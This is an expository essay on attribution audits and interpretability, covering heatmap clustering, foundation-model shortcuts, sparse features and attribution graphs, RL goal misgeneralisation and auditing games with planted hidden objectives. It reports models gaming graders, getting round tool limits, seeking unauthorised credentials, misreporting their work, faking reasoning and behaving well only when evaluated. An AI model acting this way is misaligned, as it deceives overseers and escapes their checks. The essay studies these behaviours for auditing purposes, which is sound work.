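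The audit found weaknesses that the overall accuracy had hidden, but it did not identify a shortcut or cluster the heatmaps. The researchers had searched for earlier audits of medical AI systems and found none. Nobody appears to have published a study that clustered a medical model's heatmaps before release and then followed the model in use to see what the audit had missed. Nobody appears to have published a reader study in which clinicians judged such clusters, either. The radiologists in the Adelaide study read X-rays, not heatmaps. So the claim that an attribution audit would have prevented a clinical failure remains untested.

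Liu and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, turned this approach into a general framework. They count a correct answer as an error if it comes from a clearly flawed decision process, because such an answer signals a high risk of later errors. They consider heatmaps and clustering very useful for exploring errors but weak evidence of risk on their own.

They also give access to the full training data a low priority, because a model's errors on its training images reveal little about its errors in use. That is sensible for reviewing errors, but searching for shortcuts requires images that contain the confounder, and the training data are the surest place to find such images.

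The framework calls for hospitals as well as developers to carry out audits. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders rarely get access to a model's code and parameters, which are commercial secrets, but that most tests need only the model's outputs. Occlusion can work with outputs alone, but LRP and gradient methods need the model's internals, so usually only the manufacturer could run an audit like SpRAy.

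### What regulators ask for

US and EU rules focus on whether a device is safe and performs well for its intended use. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe their training data, test on independent data and report results for relevant patient groups. It does not require heatmaps or other attribution evidence for market entry. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent body must review most diagnostic software, including the clinical evidence.

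The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most such software. Manufacturers must check their data for possible biases, document how the system works and give users enough information to interpret its output. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027. An attribution audit could help manufacturers meet these duties, but the Act does not require one. Liu and colleagues point out that reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI call for an analysis of errors. But a shortcut that keeps working throughout the trial may produce few errors to analyse.

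## Does the method carry over to large language models?

Researchers can compute attributions for large language models, and since 2024 some have clustered the results. But nobody appears to have run a full attribution audit on a large language model, in which a person judges every cluster. The need for such an audit is already clear from image foundation models, which fall between the classifiers discussed so far and language models.

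### Shortcuts that pass from one model to many

A foundation model learns from a very large collection of data, usually without labels for any particular task. It turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers on which other developers can train small classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found shortcuts in such representations and warned that every classifier built on them may inherit those shortcuts.

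They imitated the COVID-19 models of the early pandemic by combining 2,597 X-rays from the NIH, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from an online repository, 342 of which showed it. They then trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the repository's images without COVID-19. The test set had only 25 of those images, so the exact rate is uncertain.

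PubMedCLIP itself has no classes for a heatmap to explain, so the researchers explained similarity instead. They measured how similar two images are to the model by multiplying their representations entry by entry and adding up the results. A method called BiLRP divides this total among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ(x) is entry k in the representation of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every score in the first heatmap by every score in the second. Suppose entry k is 4 for one X-ray (3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs) and 2 for another (all from printed text). The entry adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the similarity, with 6 from pairing text with text and 2 from pairing lungs with text.

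Kauffmann and colleagues present pairs of COVID-19 X-rays in which the similarity came from text printed on both images. To find this, they did not need to know where the images came from or what task a developer had in mind. They then examined three general-purpose foundation models, using ImageNet images of trucks and fish. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on each model, with an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

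| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of garbage truck pictures, a shortcut already known from supervised networks. Adding the logo to every picture lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points and the supervised network's by only 0.6. In the fish pictures, all three foundation models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish.

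Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences mainly to how the models learned. Printed text and faces help CLIP match pictures with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and they can often do this using only a person in the middle. A developer who searched the truck and fish pictures for confounders would therefore not have learned which shortcut each model used.

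The researchers also switched off the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, which raised accuracy on the trucks with logos to 85.0%. Correcting the foundation model benefits every classifier later built on it, whereas developers would have to repeat a correction to a classifier for each new task.

Other shortcuts were not tied to any one part of the image. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it tested sometimes gave right answers for wrong reasons. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector that flags defective products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers split the relevance by spatial frequency instead of by pixel and found that the scattered part came from fine detail. When they replaced the software that shrinks the images with a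 better version, which smooths such detail away, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

All these experiments used images. Kauffmann and colleagues write that extending the approach to other kinds of data "seems straightforward", because LRP now works on the types of network behind language models. LRP can therefore compute the attributions, which is the first step of an audit, but the later steps depend on properties of image classifiers that language models lack.

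### What breaks when the output is text

SpRAy audits one class at a time. A language model selects each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, but tokens make poor classes for an audit. The model can write "the" for unrelated reasons, and it can express a single decision, such as refusing a request, in many different ways.

SpRAy also compares heatmaps cell by cell. The corner of one photograph corresponds roughly to the corner of another, but the twelfth word of one prompt has no particular relation to the twelfth word of the next. Researchers could align brain scans by warping them to fit a standard brain, but prompts have no comparable template.

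Attribution explains one number, such as the score for "horse". A 500-token answer has a probability for each token, so there are 500 numbers to explain. An analyst can combine them into one score for the whole answer, but routine grammar and wording may then affect that score more than the decision the analyst wants to study. The analyst can instead explain a single token, but this requires knowing where in the answer that decision occurs.

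Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model reasons for several pages, runs a program and reports a result, an attribution of the final report may point mostly to the model's own reasoning, which needs an explanation too. An unintended strategy might be visible only in the whole sequence of steps, because each step looks normal on its own.

### The cost of comparing everything with everything

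Comparing each of n heatmaps with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 1,000 classes of 1,280 images, roughly the size of ImageNet, comparing only within classes takes

1,000 × (1,280 × 1,279)/2 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁸

comparisons. Treating all 1.28 million images as one set takes

(1,280,000 × 1,279,999)/2 ≈ 8.2 × 10¹¹

Dividing the data by class therefore reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 1,000, but a language model has no ready-made classes. Its data can also be far larger. If the 1.28 million items were conversations of 1,000 tokens each, comparing the model's choices token by token would involve about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

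Most of these comparisons are unnecessary, because SpRAy links each heatmap only to its k nearest neighbours. If k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, 1.28 million heatmaps need only about 18 million links. Approximate neighbour search can find most of these links without comparing every pair. One common method builds a rough network of similar heatmaps, then looks for a heatmap's neighbours by moving through the network towards closer matches. If each search checked 1,000 heatmaps, the total would be about 1.3 billion comparisons instead of 820 billion.

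The search will miss some true neighbours. This hardly matters in a large cluster, but a rare strategy would appear as a group with barely more than k members, and missing neighbours could break up a group that small.

Faster search doesn't shorten human review. If 1,000 classes have four clusters each and a reviewer spends five minutes on each cluster, the review takes about 333 hours. Asking for fewer clusters would save time but could put different strategies in the same cluster. A general-purpose language model does far more than 1,000 kinds of things, so the list of clusters would probably be longer.

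### Scoring the words of the prompt

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a heatmap is a score for each token of the prompt. The original LRP rule divides up a sum of contributions, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention layers. In these layers, the input determines how much information moves from one position to another, so LRP needs additional rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions left out the transformer's other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

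An attention-aware version of LRP that Achtibat and others published in 2024 computes

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here z is the output to be explained, ∇̃z is its gradient under modified rules, and ⊙ multiplies each input value by its entry in that gradient. This takes one backward pass through the network per output. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that needs no hand-written rules for each new architecture. It works backwards through the record of calculations the software already keeps.

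It is therefore practical to compute relevance across a whole dataset. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for a forecasting model, averaging the size of each input's relevance over many samples. The average is meaningful because each input represents the same variable in every sample, which is not true of the words in a prompt.

Token heatmaps also show only which words mattered, not what the model did with them. If a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, the suggestion could score highly whether the model checked it or merely copied it. This can mislead readers because, under the conservation property, the token scores add up to the model's output score, which makes the heatmap seem like a complete explanation. No published audit appears to have clustered such heatmaps across a language model's outputs and found an unintended strategy.

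### Sparse features

Features inside the model avoid the problem of alignment, because the same feature can occur anywhere in a text. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one token, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce.

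Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used such features at OpenAI to find causes of bad behaviour. They estimated how much less likely an answer would become if a feature returned to its average level:

δ ≈ −g(a − ā)

Here a is the feature's level at one token, ā is its average over many texts, and g is the gradient of the loss, where the loss measures how unlikely the answer is. If the feature is 3 above its average and g is −0.2, then δ is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. Computing the change exactly would take a separate run of the model for each feature, and the autoencoders typically have 2 million features. Gradients make it possible to estimate the change for all of them in one calculation.

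The features mean the same thing in every prompt, so the scores can be averaged over tokens and prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also subtracted the scores for a good answer from those for a bad answer to the same prompt, which removes much of what the two answers have in common.

One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and another sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The analysis used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. The same feature, which responded to provocative political writing, ranked first in both. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

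This is good evidence of a shared internal cause that the two behaviours alone would not have suggested. But someone first had to notice each behaviour and collect examples of it, so the method diagnoses known problems rather than searching for unknown ones. The steering results also do not show how much of either behaviour the feature leaves unexplained.

Searching more broadly is difficult because there are so many features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for things like syntax that are irrelevant to safety. To reduce this number, it tests averaging the model's activations over each whole turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then has one short list of features, whatever its length.

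In one test, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

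These results are preliminary, but averaging produces lists of equal length with matching entries, which a clustering program requires. However, averaging can hide brief events. If a feature reaches a level of 10 at a single token in a 500-token turn, that adds only 0.02 to its average.

### Clustering feature circuits

An earlier experiment came closer to SpRAy. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each sparse feature affected an output of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and how much the features affected one another. Keeping only the strong effects leaves a circuit, which is a network of features leading from input to output.

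The researchers first used a circuit to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier that used only gender would have scored 100% on a test set from the same source. The researchers judged from example texts that 55 of the circuit's 67 features were irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women, and they switched those 55 off. The table shows results on a balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time.

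| Classifier | Profession correct | Agrees with gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers built the final classifier without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, yet it nearly matched one trained on balanced data. The same attempt with neurons failed because almost none were interpretable. However, gender is an easy shortcut to recognise, and the researchers had chosen it themselves.

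They then looked for behaviours that nobody had specified. They took passages of ordinary text in which the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently, and clustered them by what was happening inside the model, in some versions by the effects of sparse features on the prediction. This replaces SpRAy's classes with a single large pool of correct answers, where shortcuts go unnoticed. Spectral clustering worked for 8,192 passages, or about 34 million pairs. It was intractable for 100,000 passages, or 5 billion pairs, so they switched to k-means.

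The procedure produced thousands of clusters, each with a circuit. One cluster contained sequences that the model continued by counting up, and another contained phrases followed by "to". The circuits revealed more than one mechanism in each of these two clusters, though each had looked like a single behaviour. Marks and colleagues do not report finding an unintended strategy among the clusters, and they describe evaluating the clusters as an open problem.

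The circuits also left a lot out. The autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activations. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But one circuit that the researchers kept small enough to label by hand, with 86 parts, accounted for only 21% of the performance. An auditor has to choose between a circuit that a person can read and one that explains most of what the model does.

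### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute, made of 30 million sparse features, for the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up the difference between the substitute and the original, and copied the original's attention patterns without explaining them. An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and one chosen output token. A program removes the weak links, and a person groups and labels related features. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked important links by suppressing features in the original model.

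One graph showed the model using a strategy much like that of the horse Hans. The researchers asked the model for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out, and mentioned that a person had got 4. The model gave 0.8 as an intermediate step, then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, although its written reasoning presented this as an honest calculation. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's working changed to fit.

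Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They also applied graphs to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden objective.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot show why the model attended to the suggested answer. They also do not readily explain why something failed to happen. In one case, the model began to comply with a disguised harmful request, and the graph could not show why the features for refusing had stayed weak.

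Each graph covers one token in one answer. A trained reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph and longer to check it with experiments, so understanding 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

Outsiders can now make such graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making them, and the website Neuronpedia hosts more than five terabytes of activations and explanations. Only the developer can do this kind of work on commercial models with private weights.

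### What one developer runs before release

In February 2026, Anthropic reported trying out attribution graphs and sparse features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with the model in April, describes something much closer to an audit of a whole dataset.

Anthropic chose sparse features that represent worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. A program recorded the highest level each feature reached in each transcript and flagged transcripts where that level would rank in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

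In one flagged transcript, the model searched a computer's files for the grading criteria for its work and found them. In another, it got around the limits of its tools to run commands directly. In a third, it had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active. The result was a valid solution, so testing the output alone would have raised no concern. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the search revealed.

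This design makes the reading manageable. If 100,000 transcripts resembled the comparison set, each feature would flag about 1,000, and people would see only the worst clusters among them. But the design also creates new ways to miss a strategy. Most of the concepts came from a list written in advance, supplemented by features that analysts had noticed in earlier investigations, so a strategy that activates none of them goes unflagged. Nobody reads the clusters that Claude discards, and Claude may not be a neutral judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had produced them, though only by 0.1 points out of 10.

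The search also groups transcripts by which features are active, but it doesn't measure whether those features caused the behaviour. In one transcript, for example, Mythos Preview looked for login credentials it had not been given while a feature for unsafe code was active. When Anthropic strengthened that feature, the model became much less likely to look for them, so the feature seems to have discouraged the behaviour rather than caused it.

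For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into sentences. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these translations and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude clustered the findings, and people reviewed the clusters. In one transcript, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", though it could not run anything, and the translations described an invented experiment. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

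The investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and so used the method more to explain suspicious behaviour than to search for strategies behind normal behaviour. But one cluster resembles the classic shortcut. In a long simulated conversation, the model gave sound advice to a dependent user, and the translations described the exchange as a graded exercise even though nobody had mentioned grading. If the model behaved well because it expected a grader, it might behave differently without one.

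The translations describe what a model represents, not what caused its answer, so they cannot settle that question. Anthropic had faced the same problem with Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused line to its script declaring that it had not. Its activations suggested that it was thinking about a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether those thoughts affected what the model wrote.

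## Can an audit reveal a misgeneralised goal?

A model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded may have a misgeneralised goal. An attribution audit might expose that goal before deployment, but only if the model already relies on evidence that the intended goal doesn't call for. The clearest tests come from video games, where researchers can change the situation and see what the agent does.

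### Pinball and a faulty score

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers. When the researchers looked at the games these heatmaps came from, they saw the agent move the ball to a switch without using the flippers, then nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch, scoring indefinitely. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong nudges, but the agent had learned to stay within the limit in Atari's software.

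This is specification gaming rather than a misgeneralised goal, because the fault was in the scoring rule, which rewarded nudging. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how well the agent scores. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its reward in a new situation because it is pursuing something else.

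The pinball agent was already nudging the table in the games the researchers had, and a player that ignores the flippers is odd enough to prompt a closer look. An agent with a misgeneralised goal plays its training games just as its makers hoped, so auditors get no such warning from its play.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. It gets a reward only for touching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The training reward is therefore equally consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

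The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained generally ran past the coin when it had been moved, but scores alone can hide this because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

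Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already applied attribution to a CoinRun agent that trained with the coin in its usual place. Their network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a discount for time. They sampled a few thousand screens from the agent's play and calculated how much a hidden layer's activations contributed to the value function:

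R = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the list of activations and F is the value estimate the network computes from them. The integral averages the gradient of F as the activations rise from zero to their actual level, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The scores add up to F(a) − F(0), the part of the estimate that the activations account for. The researchers then reduced the scores to a few recurring patterns and named each by looking at the screens that matched it best. This procedure comes close to an attribution audit of a whole dataset.

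The patterns made sense, since coins generally raised the estimated chance of success, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved background shape for a coin. When the researchers removed the buzzsaw pattern from the network to check it, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

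An auditor would probably have approved this agent, since it recognised the coin and assigned it positive value. But on levels where the coin had been moved, the same published network also headed for the end and reached the coin only by accident.

Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the network should raise its estimate by 2% when the end comes into view. It could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate throughout training. An auditor who saw the second set of scores might conclude that the agent strongly wants coins and dislikes walls, although that split is an accident of training.

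The other reason is that the value function does not choose the actions. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent's value function and policy separately. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the value function's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no significant difference to it. Gradient heatmaps of the value function marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even though the value function had learned to favour the wall. An audit of the value function could therefore have exposed a wrong goal that was not the one the agent acted on.

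### When two goals call for the same actions

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether an agent has the intended goal G or some other goal G′, and that both would produce the same action in every situation the audit covers. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the audit:

P(G | data) / P(G′ | data) = [P(G) / P(G′)] × [P(data | G) / P(data | G′)]

If the data are the agent's actions, the last fraction is 1, because they are equally likely under both goals. A developer who initially thought G nine times as likely as G′ should still think so after a million flawless runs.

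Attributions add a second kind of data, which can change how likely each goal seems if the two goals require different information. An agent that only moves right needs to see obstacles but not coins. If removing the coin from the screen never changed an agent's actions, even when the coin was close by, that would be evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing it. A heatmap of the policy might show the same thing without a new level.

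Often, though, an agent would use the same evidence to pursue either goal. If a heatmap highlights the coin at the moment the agent jumps, the agent could be jumping to get the coin, jumping over it to avoid it, or using it as a landmark for the wall behind it. A positive score means the coin raises the agent's value estimate, so the agent is probably not avoiding it. But the coin would also raise the estimate if the agent used it as a landmark for the end of the level.

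Two more of Langosco and colleagues' experiments are cases of this kind. In one, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A heatmap from training would have marked the keys whether the agent had learned to pursue them as a means of opening chests or as a goal in their own right.

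In the other experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The colour and shape of the original line occupied the same pixels, so a heatmap could not have shown which mattered.

Internal features might separate colour from shape, but goals are harder to separate. A network might have one feature for "near the coin" and another for "near the end", but the two would be active together throughout training. An auditor who names features by looking at the screens that activate them most would see much the same screens for both.

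Researchers studying game-playing agents have mostly not tested the claims they base on heatmaps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. One popular claim was that agents playing Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks. Researchers had concluded this because heatmaps often highlight the tunnels, and Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted their own heatmaps the same way. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the strong highlighting did not move to the tunnel's new position. They used a different agent and different heatmap methods from Lapuschkin and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but a heatmap of the original layout could not have shown that the highlighting depended on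 where the tunnel was.

Heatmap studies of these agents also rarely cover many situations systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies LRP to game agents, identifies only two earlier studies that analysed such maps quantitatively.

### Changing the situation

The main reply to the argument is that auditors can create situations in which the goals would lead to different actions, instead of relying on the ones they are given.

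*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Heatmaps of standard agents marked the ball and both paddles as important, which seemed right. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents played no better than chance. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the correlation between their heights is above 0.99, and an agent can position itself by watching the paddle instead of the ball. The heatmaps were correct that the opponent's paddle mattered, but observers had assumed the agents had a legitimate reason to use it. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of altered Atari games for such tests, warns that these heatmaps lead people to think the agent has understood the game.

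The researchers had noticed the problem in a different type of agent, which calculates named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and uses a decision tree to choose its action. The tree showed that the agent was comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. Removing the opponent from the list of objects produced an agent that could play both versions of the game. Delfosse and colleagues call the flaw "goal misalignment", but it is closer to an ordinary shortcut, because the agents lost their skill instead of using it for another purpose.

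*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a readable decision tree on a case that fits the definition better. In its small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Training on random positions produced a tree that solved the new layouts and was still readable. These trees answer part of the argument, because a reader can see what the rule would do in situations that never occurred. But the developer has to build the agent this way from the start, and games with a few named objects suit the approach unusually well.

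Variation during training can prevent the problem as well as expose it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then coped with coins anywhere in the level. But the amount of variation needed is hard to predict. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

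Research on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour, also addresses how many situations an observer needs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two reasons why the task can fail. Some rewards differ only superficially, such as when one is double the other, and lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far, and an observer can tell these apart by choosing new environments. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

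These results are encouraging, but they depend on the assumption that the agent acts to maximise one fixed reward in every environment. The CoinRun agent breaks this assumption, since its value function and policy favoured different things. The observer also has to describe the possible states in advance, which is feasible for a maze but not for a general-purpose assistant.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs of being evaluated, passing a finite set of tests doesn't distinguish it from other models that would also pass. Some of those models may behave badly outside the tests. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply fully when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and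 less reliably when the signs were only implicit.

He concludes that confirming a model's goals would require information beyond its inputs and outputs. This supports looking inside models but does not show that current tools can find what matters. Attribution might help when a model relies on signs that it is being tested, because the intended goal does not need those signs. An audit could then show high scores for the words that reveal the test, and the auditor could remove those words.

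### Objectives planted in language models

Researchers test whether auditors can discover a language model's objective by planting one and asking others to look for it. In an auditing game published in 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and used both along with adversarial prompts. The fourth team could only query the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the success to inspecting which sparse features were active. The game cannot show how much each tool contributed, because there were so few teams and they used several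 tools at once.

AuditBench allows a more careful comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or agreeing with users who are wrong. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

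| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text | Input without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun | Control of the chat format | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but they needed more control than a chat window gives and a second model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat.

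These auditing methods seem to work partly by drawing out the training data. Having the model complete raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the auditing agent made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked there.

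Sparse features and a related technique, the logit lens, which translates activations into words, gave little benefit on average. In one group of runs, sparse features helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but two of the text-based tools raised this to 15. The agent also did not always follow up on relevant features. A model that cheated on programming tests had active features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

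None of the set-ups scored the words of the prompt by how much they contributed to the answer, and none let the agent search the training data. The benchmark therefore provides no direct evidence about input attribution.

The models in these studies are easier to audit than a CoinRun agent in one respect, because a thorough tester can observe a planted behaviour by giving the right prompt. A misgeneralised goal causes no unwanted behaviour until the situation changes in the right way. The CoinRun agent is easier to audit in another respect, because nobody trained it to conceal anything.

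### How planting an objective affects the search

Success also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. To study this effect, Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

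The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. In one method, the researchers worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how an unwanted goal might arise naturally, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to audit. Models that learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of a model that had it were also often among the hardest. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models but 16.3% for those trained by imitation.

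The best results generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A developer auditing a new model often has no such version, because an earlier one may share the unwanted goal or differ in thousands of harmless ways. The models tested had only about one billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its program collects answers from a model, looks for something unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the names "max" and "min" misled Google's Gemma 3 about what a short piece of code did. The model misdescribed the code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the program changed the names to "a" and "b".

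The researchers then asked another AI model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, sparse features or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

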